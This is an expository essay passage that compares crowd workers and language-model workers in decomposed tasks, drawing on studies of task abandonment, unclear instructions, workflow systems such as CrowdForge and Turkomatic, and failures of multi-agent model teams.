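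The abandoned work was also worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experts and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing, submitted tasks scored 0.74 and abandoned ones 0.33. Over the eight documents, quality rose among people who submitted and fell among those who did not. Han and colleagues interpret the fall as declining engagement.

Selection could produce the same curve even if no worker's judgments got worse. Almost everyone who abandoned the task after reaching the eighth document had failed a quality check, and one of the checks was whether they had judged two of the documents sensibly. The workers still present late in the abandoned tasks were therefore mostly people who had judged badly.

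Workers who did good work also abandoned tasks. In all, 812 people submitted tasks on some topics and abandoned others, and their judgements were good on the topics they submitted and poor on those they abandoned. A worker who gives up on the traffic paragraph might do well on the one about shops, and another worker may find the traffic paragraph easy. When Han and colleagues surveyed 100 Mechanical Turk workers about why they abandon tasks, 71% said that pay had a strong influence and nearly 65% said the same of the time required.

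### A parent waiting for a missing child

If a worker leaves a batch of 10,000 images, the requester still has the images that others have labelled. In a decomposition tree, however, a node (the parent) cannot merge the answers from the nodes below it (its children) until all of them have arrived. Workers abandoned 35% of the relevance tasks in which they had judged at least one document. If paragraph writers left as often, all three paragraphs of the main-street essay would arrive on the first attempt only 27% of the time (0.65³).

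The parent also has to wait for its slowest child. If one worker in ten takes an hour longer than the others, a parent with ten children will wait the extra hour 65% of the time.

Requesters therefore set a timeout, after which the platform offers the microtask to someone else. Hata and colleagues allowed two and a half hours for microtasks that took about four minutes, so that nobody would feel rushed. Such a long limit does little harm when the labels are independent. But in a tree, a worker who closes the browser may hold up the parent task for two and a half hours, and one such departure at each of the splitting, writing and merging stages would add seven and a half hours. With a shorter limit, the task is reassigned sooner, but slow, careful workers are cut off and lose their pay. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) describes how platforms pass some of their costs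 on to workers as unpaid activities, and time spent on an expired task is one of them.

Requesters can also ask for more workers than they need and go ahead once enough have answered, as Soylent did. If 35% of workers leave, all five workers in a group will finish 12% of the time, but at least three will finish 76% of the time. This works when the five are doing the same microtask. A second paragraph about shops cannot replace a missing one about traffic, so a task tree needs spare workers for each subtask.

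### Models and long runs of work

A model worker does not get tired. Its ten-thousandth call is as good as its first if the input is the same, because each call starts afresh. Calls can still fail or reach a length limit before the answer is complete, so a tree of models needs timeouts too, but a program can repeat the call immediately without finding a new worker.

In a long conversation, a model reads everything written so far before each new answer, including its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of this using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

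If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake is

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

If accuracy is constant, *H*, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error, is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement on single steps therefore allows much longer tasks. But accuracy was not constant in this test. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first step and lasted longest, yet its chance of an unbroken run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% would give the same result, so the model's accuracy must have fallen as it went on.

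Sinha and colleagues considered whether errors came from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To find out, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models did worse than at the start, which shows that length had an effect. Models also did worse the more wrong answers the history contained, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but still got worse when it did. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a wrong total becomes more likely after a series of wrong totals.

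Models make errors more often as the work goes on, which looks like fatigue. But a pause would not help, because the conversation would be the same afterwards. Asking models to recheck their earlier work did not reliably help either, and a majority vote over several answers improved accuracy only slightly. Removing old turns from the conversation worked much better.

Models that reason before they answer largely avoided the problem. Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after an error-free one. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps within a single answer. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six.

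Newer models have replaced all of these, so the step counts are out of date. Sinha and colleagues say their results describe the models of the time and might change with further training. Their result for thinking models suggests that self-conditioning should be a smaller problem for current models that reason before answering, but they tested this on only one family of models and one kind of sum.

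Models can go wrong in more ways on real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs by AI agents and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 48% of failures in simulated household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in a test of general assistants. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates because it is often hard to tell which step of a run was wrong.

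### Why short, separate nodes help

In a decomposition tree, each node can be a new call that contains only its question and the answers it needs. This keeps the input short and leaves out the worker's own earlier mistakes, which removes most of the effect of each. Sinha and colleagues' other tests support this. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number, or only had to add two numbers, on each turn. They got worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers.

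The nodes have to be separate as well as short. Sinha and colleagues found no consistent benefit from dividing a fixed amount of addition into smaller turns within one conversation, and Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns than with fewer large ones. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes when they worked through small pieces in a row, but a model that does the same in one conversation also accumulates a longer history.

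Removing old turns was easy in the adding task because the latest total contained everything the model needed. No single paragraph of an essay does this, so the worker who merges the essay must read them all. That worker's input grows with the number of child tasks and includes any mistakes made in them. Sinha and colleagues planted errors only in the model's own earlier answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether other workers' wrong answers would also make a merging model more error-prone.

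## Workers who misread the instructions

A rested and conscientious worker can still do the wrong task. Suppose a requester needs a photograph of Yosemite for a brochure and asks for one with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work for free, sometimes with conditions. A worker sends a link to a photograph that the requester is not allowed to print. This could have happened in at least four ways, each needing a different remedy.

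| What went wrong | What would help |
|---|---|
| The worker read as far as "photograph" and stopped | Shorten the request, or put the licence first |
| The worker read it all, but thought that any picture on a free website would do | Show a picture that qualifies and one that does not |
| The licence allows reuse but not in advertising, and the request did not mention a brochure | Say what the picture is for |
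| The worker had never heard of Creative Commons | Explain the term, or find a worker who knows it |

The requester sees only an unusable photograph and has to guess the cause. A wrong guess can make things worse. Adding a paragraph that explains licences helps a worker who did not know the term, but it gives a worker who stopped reading more text to skip. If the requester blames carelessness and posts the same request again, the next worker may make the same mistake.

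### Soylent's Human Macro study

The picture request is based on a test of the Human Macro, the part of Soylent that let writers describe any editing job in ordinary words and send it to crowd workers. Bernstein and colleagues tested it on five jobs: putting a passage into the present tense, finding a picture for a paragraph, commenting on a paragraph, collecting citations and tidying a list of addresses. They recruited five computer science students and five administrative staff to write one request each. To avoid influencing the wording, they showed each person an example of the text before and after the job instead of describing it. One of the researchers, who knew Mechanical Turk well, also wrote a request for each job. Five workers answered each of the 15 requests.

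On average, 88% of workers understood the request and made an honest attempt, and 70.8% produced a flawless result. The 88% figure combines understanding with effort, so it doesn't show how many of the other 12% misread the request and how many barely tried.

All the workers understood the request to change the tense, but only 20% to 60% of the results were flawless, and some workers missed a single verb. For the picture request, 60% to 75% of workers understood what to do, and the same share of results were flawless. Workers had difficulty because the job required both a picture and proof of its Creative Commons licence. Some read only far enough to learn that they needed a picture, then found one and left. The requests that succeeded mentioned the licence in the title.

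Workers can easily miss a second requirement because their answer already looks finished once they have met the first. Haste probably contributes too, since reading further can only add work.

Experience with the site did not obviously help. Averaged over the five jobs, the researcher's requests got flawless results 66% of the time, the students' 70% and the administrative staff's 82%. Each group had only one request per job, so these differences may be due to chance.

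### How clear ordinary tasks are

Workers regularly encounter unclear tasks. For *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) surveyed 100 highly rated workers on the platform CrowdFlower. About half said that up to 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, 37% put the share between 31% and 60%, and 14% put it above 60%. Even so, 27% of workers completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across. Language was part of the problem, as a fifth of workers used a translator on more than half of their tasks. Gadiraju and colleagues point out that requesters often don't know their instructions are unclear, so they treat the resulting mistakes as bad faith and refuse to pay.

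Workers rate most tasks as fairly clear. When Gadiraju and colleagues had five workers rate each of 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks, the average was 3.77 out of 5. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, took one task from each of 135 requesters and got an average of 4.10 for vocabulary, order and description of the data wanted. They suspect survivorship bias, because requesters who write bad instructions get bad results and leave the site. Their raters also saw only screenshots, so they may have missed ambiguities that appear only while doing the task, such as whether to include a wolf in a set of dog pictures.

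Wu and Quinn tested how instructions affect results by writing eight versions of one task and giving each to 15 workers. The task was to copy information from a picture and supply a shortened web address, and many workers forgot to shorten the address. The basic version broke seven common rules for writing instructions, and each of the others followed just one. Accuracy was 30 percentage points higher than in the basic version when the instructions named the tool to use, and 20 points higher when they included examples. With so few workers, neither gain was statistically significant, although both versions did significantly better than the weakest of the eight.

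The version that explained how the requester would judge the work was 199 words long, about twice the length of the others. The share of workers who accepted the task after seeing it was 45 percentage points lower than for the basic version. Very detailed instructions may therefore drive workers away.

### Examples, trial runs and tests

Examples take little space and can correct a misunderstanding that the worker is unaware of. The Human Macro's form suggested including one and showed the requester a preview of what workers would see. The preview may have been less useful, because a requester who knows what the instructions are supposed to mean can easily read that meaning into it. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) reports that a 2012 study of a similar system, Fantasktic, found that guiding requesters through writing a task improved the results, but that previews and automatic tutorials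 for workers had no effect.

A trial run shows requesters how someone else reads their instructions. The Human Macro let requesters try a job on one sentence or paragraph first. In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017) tested a fuller trial run with seven experienced requesters, who each designed three tasks. One task was to classify websites as for or against legalising marijuana, which left it unclear how to classify a newspaper's neutral report of a court ruling. Three to seven workers tried a few items and commented, and the requesters revised their instructions. New workers then did either the original or the revised task. Without knowing which results came from which version, the requesters preferred those from the revised tasks 51 times and those from the originals 31 times.

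Gaikwad and colleagues assigned workers to the two versions at random, so the improvement came from the task design rather than better workers. About half of the comments were about the interface and its accessibility, so clearer wording was only part of the improvement. A short trial misses problems that occur only in rare items.

A qualification test, which workers must pass before they can take a task, works best when the problem is that workers lack knowledge the task requires. For example, Soylent's proofreaders did not know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they could not tell that a writer had meant "GUIs". A short test on computing terms would have found people who could. Requesters can also include a question that only someone who has read the instructions will answer correctly. But if an instruction can reasonably be read in two ways, a test that accepts only one will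 exclude careful workers who chose the other.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Disagreement between workers can come from gaps in the instructions, although requesters often treat it as a sign that someone made a mistake. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) used disagreement to find these gaps. They observed that complete guidelines are often too much work to write, even for a concept that seems simple. Two careful workers may label a wolf differently because the requester never decided whether wolves belong in the category. Screening out poor workers does not fix the instructions, and it can lead requesters to reject honest work.

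In Revolt, several workers label each item independently. If they disagree, they explain their choices, and workers then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups. The requester can decide what to do with a whole group at once. The explanations also help separate ambiguity from carelessness, since a worker who clicked at random will struggle to give a reason. This process takes more work per item, but the requester only has to settle the cases that come up.

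### Letting workers ask

Workers can also ask what an instruction means. Manam and Quinn planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks. One task asked for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie" without naming the film, and another gave a temperature range without specifying Celsius or Fahrenheit. Some of the 304 workers could only answer the task as written. Others could either send the requester a question with a suggested answer or rewrite the instructions themselves. Some of these workers got a reply within three minutes, and the rest went ahead on their own guess.

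Workers with no way to ask were right 39% of the time. Those who asked questions or rewrote the instructions but got no reply were right about as often, at 41% and 40%. With a reply, accuracy rose to 63% for asking and 64% for rewriting. Workers could spot most of the ambiguities but often could not tell which reading the requester wanted. Each unconfirmed guess also became part of the instructions for later workers, so the wrong guesses cancelled out the benefit of the right ones.

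Replies added little time. The median worker needed 173 seconds with them and 136 without. But the requester has to be available, and here the researchers played the requester and knew where the ambiguities were. An ordinary requester might answer less well. In a decomposition tree, whoever wrote the subtask should answer, but under Ought's rules that person may have left after 15 minutes. The question would then have to go back up the tree as a new task, to someone who can see only what the first person wrote down.

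### How many requirements a model can follow

Two of the four causes matter less when the worker is a language model, because it processes the whole prompt before answering and can interpret terms such as "GUI" and "Creative Commons licence". It still lacks private facts, such as which brochure a company's staff mean by "the spring one".

A model may take in every instruction and still not follow them all. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity*, a review of this research, that most errors on long lists were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed later ones more often than earlier ones, much as a person who stopped reading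 partway might.

Models have since become much better at this test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) reports that newer models included every word on lists of 500. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words on a list of 5,000, and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half on a list of 2,000.

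Including a word is an easy requirement, because the model only has to do it once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of requirement, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Each prompt combined up to 12 of them, and a program checked the answers. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the requirements less than half the time when given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer requirements.

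Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so small error rates compound as they do across the nodes of a tree. As the list of requirements grew, compliance fell most for those the model had to track while writing. Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words instead of 50, which suggests that the model had interpreted the instruction correctly but could not carry it out exactly. These near misses resemble the missed verb in the Human Macro study more than the missing licence.

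*ComplexIF* (2026) tests models on requirements that build up over a conversation. Models met 90.6% of the requirements that users routinely state, such as staying within a topic, but only 37.5% of those that a program could check, such as format rules. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Kutomanov cites a study in which 66% of answers followed all ten instructions when judged by a model, but only 21% did when checked by a program.

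A model usually gives no sign that it has missed something, much like the worker who finds a picture and leaves. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) emphasises that no error message appears when a model drops an instruction. Someone has to check the answer against the full list of instructions, and a program can do this only for requirements such as length or format.

Soylent's users succeeded by moving the licence requirement into the title, and a similar remedy works on models. In one of the studies Kutomanov reviews, models met 22 percentage points more of their requirements when the prompt repeated them all at the end. Other remedies have done less. Vasileva found that having models plan before writing made no difference, and that letting them correct their answer or make five attempts helped them handle only one or two more requirements. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, having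 a model reorganise the list of instructions first helped weak models a lot, but either didn't help strong ones or made them worse.

Dividing the work should help if it also divides the requirements. Vasileva's results fit a simple formula, in which the average model meets each of *k* requirements with probability

0.72 × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

That gives 41% for each of eight requirements and 56% for each of four, so two nodes with four requirements each should do better than one node with all eight. The gain may be smaller for the best models. *LIFT* (2026) found that requirements for other parts of a document only mildly affected frontier models, while smaller models kept getting worse. Some requirements, such as a limit on the total length, cannot be split between nodes.

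### When every copy misreads alike

Like human workers, language models have trouble with instructions that have two reasonable readings. A model given the Harry Potter question can ask which film the requester means if the workflow lets it reply. Otherwise it has to choose a film, and it may not mention that it made a choice.

Crowd workers often interpret an ambiguous question differently. When Manam and Quinn asked for the price of an iPhone without naming a currency, workers in the United States answered in dollars and workers in India in rupees. The requester could see from the differing answers that the question was incomplete. Copies of one model have the same training and receive the same prompt, so they may all answer in dollars.

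Suppose that 70% of people choose one reading and 30% the other. Five independent workers will disagree 83% of the time. If a model chooses the first reading 98% of the time, five copies will disagree only about 10% of the time. The copies do better than people if the requester meant the first reading, and almost always fail if the requester meant the second. In both cases the requester usually sees five matching answers, so a method like Revolt's, which depends on disagreement, rarely has any to use.

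The requester can instruct a model to list the possible readings of an instruction before it answers, or to state which one it chose. Using several different models may also help, as long as they don't all prefer the same reading. A trial run is more useful when every copy of a model misreads an instruction in the same way, because one trial answer can reveal a mistake that all of them would otherwise repeat. The requester still has to choose a trial item that contains the ambiguity and notice when the answer follows the wrong reading, for example by using the wrong currency.

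## Workers who split and merge tasks badly

In a decomposition tree, the worker who divides a task also writes the instructions for its subtasks. That worker has to judge what a stranger can do alone and how the results will fit together. The worker who merges the results then has to deal with whatever the first worker did not foresee. Soylent avoided much of this because its designers divided the work themselves, using the same three Find-Fix-Verify rounds for every paragraph. CrowdForge left part of the dividing to crowd workers, and Turkomatic left them nearly all of it.

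### An encyclopedia article in 36 pieces

Smus's *CrowdForge* describes the system he built with Robert Kraut and Niki Kittur. The system has three kinds of microtask, modelled on MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. In a partition task, a worker splits a problem into smaller ones. In a map task, a worker solves one of these smaller problems, and in a reduce task, a worker combines several results into one.

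The developers had crowd workers write five articles about New York City, each in four steps:

1. One worker wrote an outline, which was a list of headings such as "History" and "Geography".
2. For each heading, several workers each submitted a single fact and the address of a web page that supported it.
3. Another worker turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph.
4. The software put the paragraphs one after another.

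Researching and writing a whole paragraph seemed too much for one microtask, so some workers collected the facts and others wrote them up. The average article took 36 microtasks, cost $3.26, and had 658 words under about five headings. For comparison, eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05, averaging 393 words. Fifteen other workers rated each article from 1 to 5 on its facts, grammar, structure and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the single-author articles 3.75 (*p* = .05). The group articles also varied less in quality. The Simple English Wikipedia article on the city got 3.95.

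The two kinds of article cost about the same, so higher spending does not explain the group articles' better ratings. But the comparison covers only 13 articles on one subject, and the raters may have liked the group articles partly because they were two-thirds longer.

New York City is also an easy subject to divide. Suitable headings can be found in any travel guide, and a paragraph on the city's history does not depend on one about getting around, so the software could join the paragraphs without a human editor. The essay on closing the main street would have been a harder test, because its paragraphs have to agree about where the drivers will go.

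### One bad outline, and a test of merging

One of the five articles had a bad outline, and its flaws carried over into the later steps. Only one worker wrote each outline, so there was no other outline to use.

The developers therefore tested whether workers could improve outlines by merging them. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Another 20 each received three of these outlines, chosen at random, and built a new one from their parts without adding anything. Judges who compared original and merged outlines preferred the merged one 61% of the time.

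The developers concluded that merging can be more effective than voting, but they did not test a version in which workers voted on three outlines and kept the winner. The winning outline would also beat the average one. If judges always agreed on which of two outlines was better, the best of three would beat a randomly chosen fourth 75% of the time, since each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Real judges disagree, so an actual vote would do worse, but it might still match 61%.

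The best outlines provide slightly more support for merging. Three merged outlines won more of their comparisons than the best original did, and the top one won 90%, compared with 74% for the best original. These figures are not quite comparable, because merged outlines competed only against originals, which were weaker on average, while originals competed against merged outlines. The clearest benefit of merging was that it produced fewer bad outlines. Judges preferred seven of the 20 originals in 35% or fewer of their comparisons, and no merged outline did that badly. A requester who mainly wants to avoid a bad outline should therefore have several workers each write one and another worker combine them, though a vote might work just as well.

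### A car comparison and a science story

For another test, the developers asked for a table to help a suburban family choose a car. One worker listed criteria, such as safety, and another listed cars. Each combination of a car and a criterion became a cell. For each cell, some workers found facts and another condensed them into a sentence. The table took 54 microtasks and cost $3.70. The developers could not get anyone to make a similar table alone, even when they offered more than they had paid the whole group.

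This result shows that dividing a job can make it acceptable to people who would otherwise refuse it, but it may not show that one person could not have done the whole job. The splitting was also unusually safe, because the software created every subtask by pairing items from two lists the workers had written, and a poor sentence about one car's safety did not harm the other cells.

A science story was a much harder test of the method. The developers worked with two professional journalists to turn a *Science* paper on how social influence affects which songs become popular into an article for general readers. The journalists helped identify the parts of a typical story, such as the opening, the methods and a quotation from an expert. The finished workflow had 31 subtasks, collected 262 pieces of work and cost about $100.

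The developers first gave workers the whole paper and asked for the most important point, but this was too much reading for one microtask. Workers did better when they saw only the abstract, along with an example that showed another paper's abstract beside its news opening. Four raters, including a journalist and the paper's first author, gave the resulting openings between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. Descriptions of the research scored lower, from 1.8 to 4.4. Workers still had to read about a whole experiment to describe it, and the developers expected longer or more complex experiments to be even harder.

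None of the openings or descriptions mentioned the important finding that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author remarked that many real reporters had missed it too, so the way the job was divided may not have caused the omission. This was the most carefully planned of CrowdForge's tests, and professionals chose the pieces. It therefore shows that crowd workers can carry out a good division of a difficult job, but provides less evidence that they can design one.

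### How Turkomatic lets workers make the plan

A CrowdForge requester still had to choose the stages in advance. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) built Turkomatic to remove that requirement. The requester typed a request in ordinary language, and crowd workers decided whether to divide it, how to divide it, and whether to divide the pieces again. Turkomatic's algorithm, called price-divide-solve, works roughly as follows:

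```
To complete a task:
    Ask a worker whether the task is simple enough
        to do for the price on offer.

    If it is:
        Workers solve the task.
        If there are several solutions, other workers vote.
        Return the chosen solution.

    If it is not:
        Workers divide the task into smaller tasks.
        If there are several divisions, other workers vote.
        Complete each smaller task by these same instructions.
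        A worker merges the results.
        Return the merged result.
```

The algorithm is recursive, meaning it applies the same instructions to every smaller task. It can handle a request of any size, but only if workers eventually stop dividing tasks.

Suppose that each division produces *b* pieces, and that workers choose to divide any task they see with probability *q*. The average number of tasks in the tree, including the original, is

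1 / (1 − *bq*),

as long as *bq* is less than 1. If workers divide into three pieces each time, the tree averages 2.5 tasks when *q* is 20%, 10 tasks when it is 30%, and 100 when it is 33%. Above a third, the average has no limit. Sensible workers divide less often as the pieces get smaller, which keeps a tree finite. But a slight tendency to divide too much can make it many times larger.

### What went wrong without supervision

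Kulkarni and colleagues ran more than twenty requests without supervising the workers. In some runs, they assigned one to three workers to each microtask. The workers produced usable results for some requests, but they also made several kinds of mistakes.

Some workers kept dividing tasks that were already simple. In one case they got down to the step "acquire a writing utensil", although crowd workers type their answers into a web page. Nearly any action can be divided further, so a worker who is asked for smaller steps can find some. The price question was supposed to prevent this, but a worker who thinks the price is too low for a simple task will also send it to be divided.

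Other divisions made sense only if one person carried out all the steps. A writer might plan a paragraph on traffic as "think about the effects of the closure" and "write down your conclusions", but a stranger who receives the second step has no conclusions to write down. If different people do the steps, the first step has to produce something the next worker can read, such as a list of five effects with a source for each.

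Workers split a request to plan a road trip into 55 subtasks. The result contained cycles, in which a subtask repeated a task higher up the tree. A worker who could not see the earlier tasks could not know that somebody was already working on them. Such a branch can continue forever because the original task now depends on a copy of itself.

Workers also lost track of what a task was for. A search for department chairs, the academics who run university departments, returned chairs from IKEA. Some requests never finished, which can happen when a single subtask goes unanswered.

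A program could prevent endless division and many cycles by limiting the depth of the tree and comparing each new subtask with the tasks above it. It cannot easily detect when a step depends on another worker's unwritten thoughts, so the worker who divides the task needs to state what each step must produce, and someone has to check that the next step can start from that output.

### Why voters chose fragile plans

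Voting did not reliably remove bad divisions in Turkomatic, because voters tended to favour the more detailed plans, which were also more fragile. They voted before anyone had tried the plans, so they could judge only how the plans looked. A plan with twelve steps looks more thorough than one with four, much as ten synonyms in Soylent were a more visible sign of work than one.

A detailed plan is useful to someone who will carry it out alone, because they can skip any step that turns out to be unnecessary. When each step goes to a stranger, every additional step adds another chance of misunderstanding and another result to merge. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time and all must succeed, a four-step plan works 81% of the time and a twelve-step plan 54%.

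Adding more voters would not have corrected this, because the voters shared the same preference. They needed information about how well each plan worked. A requester could get some of that information by having workers try small parts of two competing plans before choosing, though that means paying for work on the losing plan.

### Experts and requesters who stepped in

Results improved when five expert workers took over. Turkomatic also showed requesters the plan as it grew and let them edit a task, correct a solution or ask for a new one. Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that this supervision improved quality substantially.

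The comparison was informal, so it does not show why the results improved. The experts may have planned better, tried harder or understood the requests better. When five people complete an entire tree, each also sees many of its tasks, so they keep some of the shared knowledge that is lost when work is divided. They can remember the original request and notice when a subtask repeats an earlier one. A controlled test would limit the same experts to one task each per tree.

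Requesters have a different advantage because they know what they want. A requester who sees a subtask about IKEA chairs can correct it at once without any skill at planning. But the requester then has to watch the work, even though Turkomatic was meant to make complex requests easier. An hour of supervision may be acceptable for a single two-hour job, but it would be much less acceptable if each of thousands of jobs needed it.

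### The objection to fixed workflows

CrowdForge's stages can be well chosen and still become unsuitable once work begins. Suppose the worker researching traffic discovers that the council has dropped the full closure and now plans to ban only lorries. All three headings need to change, but the worker's microtask is to write a paragraph about traffic, and the worker has nowhere to report that the outline is out of date.

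Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that this is a basic limit on workflows, because complex goals require people to change their plans in ways nobody can specify beforehand. They studied 22 workers in six online teams that followed workflows on web development projects. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a reader's notes on the study, explains that workers could not adopt a better plan even when they found one. The workflow also encouraged them to focus on their own steps and lose sight of the finished product. Teams organised around roles could discuss a problem and change the plan together.

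Defenders of fixed workflows can answer that workers also fail when they are free to plan, as Turkomatic's runs showed. Retelny and colleagues themselves found that workflows helped people coordinate. A requester who repeats the same kind of job can also test a workflow, find the step that fails and correct it, which is hard if the plan changes every time. The plan rarely needs to change for jobs like the New York City articles or car tables.

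Workflows can also allow some changes without giving workers complete freedom. A "return to planner" option would let the traffic researcher report the council's decision so that a planner could revise the outline. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues used larger units of work than microtasks. Paid experts completed linked parts of a design or engineering project, and software managed the hand-overs between them. An expert responsible for a larger part can adapt more of it without asking anyone.

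These compromises work when someone recognises that the plan has failed and has the authority to change it. They do not fully answer the objection, because a new kind of problem may require changing every part at once. But they suggest that workflows fail to varying degrees, and that the damage depends on how often the work shows the plan to be wrong.

### Teams of models repeat steps and fail to stop

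Designers of model systems have borrowed directly from this research. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviewed 107 papers to compare how people arrange crowd workers and model workers. In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model, or different models, work on parts of one job and message each other. Each is called an agent, and often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and collects the results.

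In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Repeated steps accounted for 15.7% of failures, and agents not recognising when to stop accounted for 12.4%. Drifting away from the task made up another 7.4%, and losing earlier parts of the conversation made up 2.8%.

Agents' repetition and failure to stop look like Turkomatic's cycles and endless subdivision, but the causes may differ. Turkomatic's workers repeated a task because they could not see the earlier one, so showing them the tasks above theirs would probably have helped. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps, as Cemri and colleagues define them, require agents to share a process and do not arise when each agent has its own private context. An agent in a shared conversation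 may repeat a step already in its input, and showing it the history again would not help.

Agents with private contexts have other problems. The same study lists "delegation without integration", in which an agent hands out work but does not use the result properly, and "scope distortion", in which a subtask changes as agents pass it on. These are closer to Turkomatic's failures because they arise when one worker passes a task or an answer to another.

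Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures they found. They got better results from the same models by changing how existing systems divided roles and checked work, which shows that the organisation caused some of the failures. But a much better model might notice a badly assigned role and work around it, so these results don't establish how many failures would remain with such a model.

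### Divisions that help and divisions that harm

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, team and test, to find out when teams are useful. A team had about the same total number of turns as a single model, so each agent in a team of three had fewer turns than a model working alone.

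On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single model. The team's agents could search news reports and company filings at the same time. But on PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, the same kind of team succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 57% for a single model. A team whose agents worked independently succeeded 17% of the time.

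The PlanCraft records include a modern version of "acquire a writing utensil". To make a stone wall, a single model looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A team of agents given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The recipe took a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and every exchange about them used turns the team needed for the game.

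Joining results without checking them also caused trouble. The independent teams' last step put the agents' outputs together without comparing them, as CrowdForge's software did with its paragraphs. These teams still did better than a single model on financial analysis, but 35% worse on a web research test that required combining information from different pages. CrowdForge could do without a human editor because its paragraphs hardly depended on each other, and model teams seem able to do without one only under the same condition.

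Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. They based these estimates on the text that agents produced during the work. When counted by wrong final answers, the teams made between 1.1 and 1.3 times as many errors as single models.

They also found that teams tended to make results worse when a single model already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Coordination adds overhead to every task, and a model that usually succeeds leaves few failures for the team to correct. This pattern is only a rough guide, because their full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance. It suggests that, as models improve, people should give a single model many of the tasks they used to divide.

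### Plans written by models and by experts

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that automatically design a team of models. Having a system design the team is the closest counterpart to asking Turkomatic's workers to make the plan. They compared the teams with a majority vote over five answers from a single model. The vote usually did as well or better, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

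The automatic designs were often simpler in practice than their descriptions suggested. In one system, agents with different roles agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases when they used GPT-5. Calling them all "assistant" worked slightly better than giving them expert roles. Another system searched for good workflows and, in seven of 14 cases, selected one that ran a single prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven workflows did worse than the ordinary five-answer vote.

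Merging also caused difficulties in one system, which generated several solutions and had a model choose between them. The model strongly favoured solutions that came early in its input, and GPT-4o picked the first one more than 45% of the time. Solutions from the later rounds of the search made up less than 15% of the final choices, so the system did a lot of work on answers it rarely used.

An expert's workflow did much better than automatic designs on a set of problems written by Jwalapuram and colleagues. In these problems, several investors buy and sell shares, and the model has to find who reaches a target profit first or last, using long tables of mostly irrelevant prices. In the expert's workflow, one agent identifies the parts of the problem. For each investor, another agent then extracts the relevant prices and a third does the calculation, and an ordinary program compares the results.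 This workflow raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% with the five-answer vote to 96.5%, at a similar cost, while the best automatic design gained about six percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a fixed workflow can work well with models. It is also a favourable case, because the researchers designed the problems to be divisible and gave them all the same structure. Like the cells in CrowdForge's car table, the investors could be handled separately until the end, and merging them required only a comparison. The workflow did not help GPT-4o, which still made mistakes when extracting prices and calculating, because dividing a task cannot make up for workers who get the pieces wrong.

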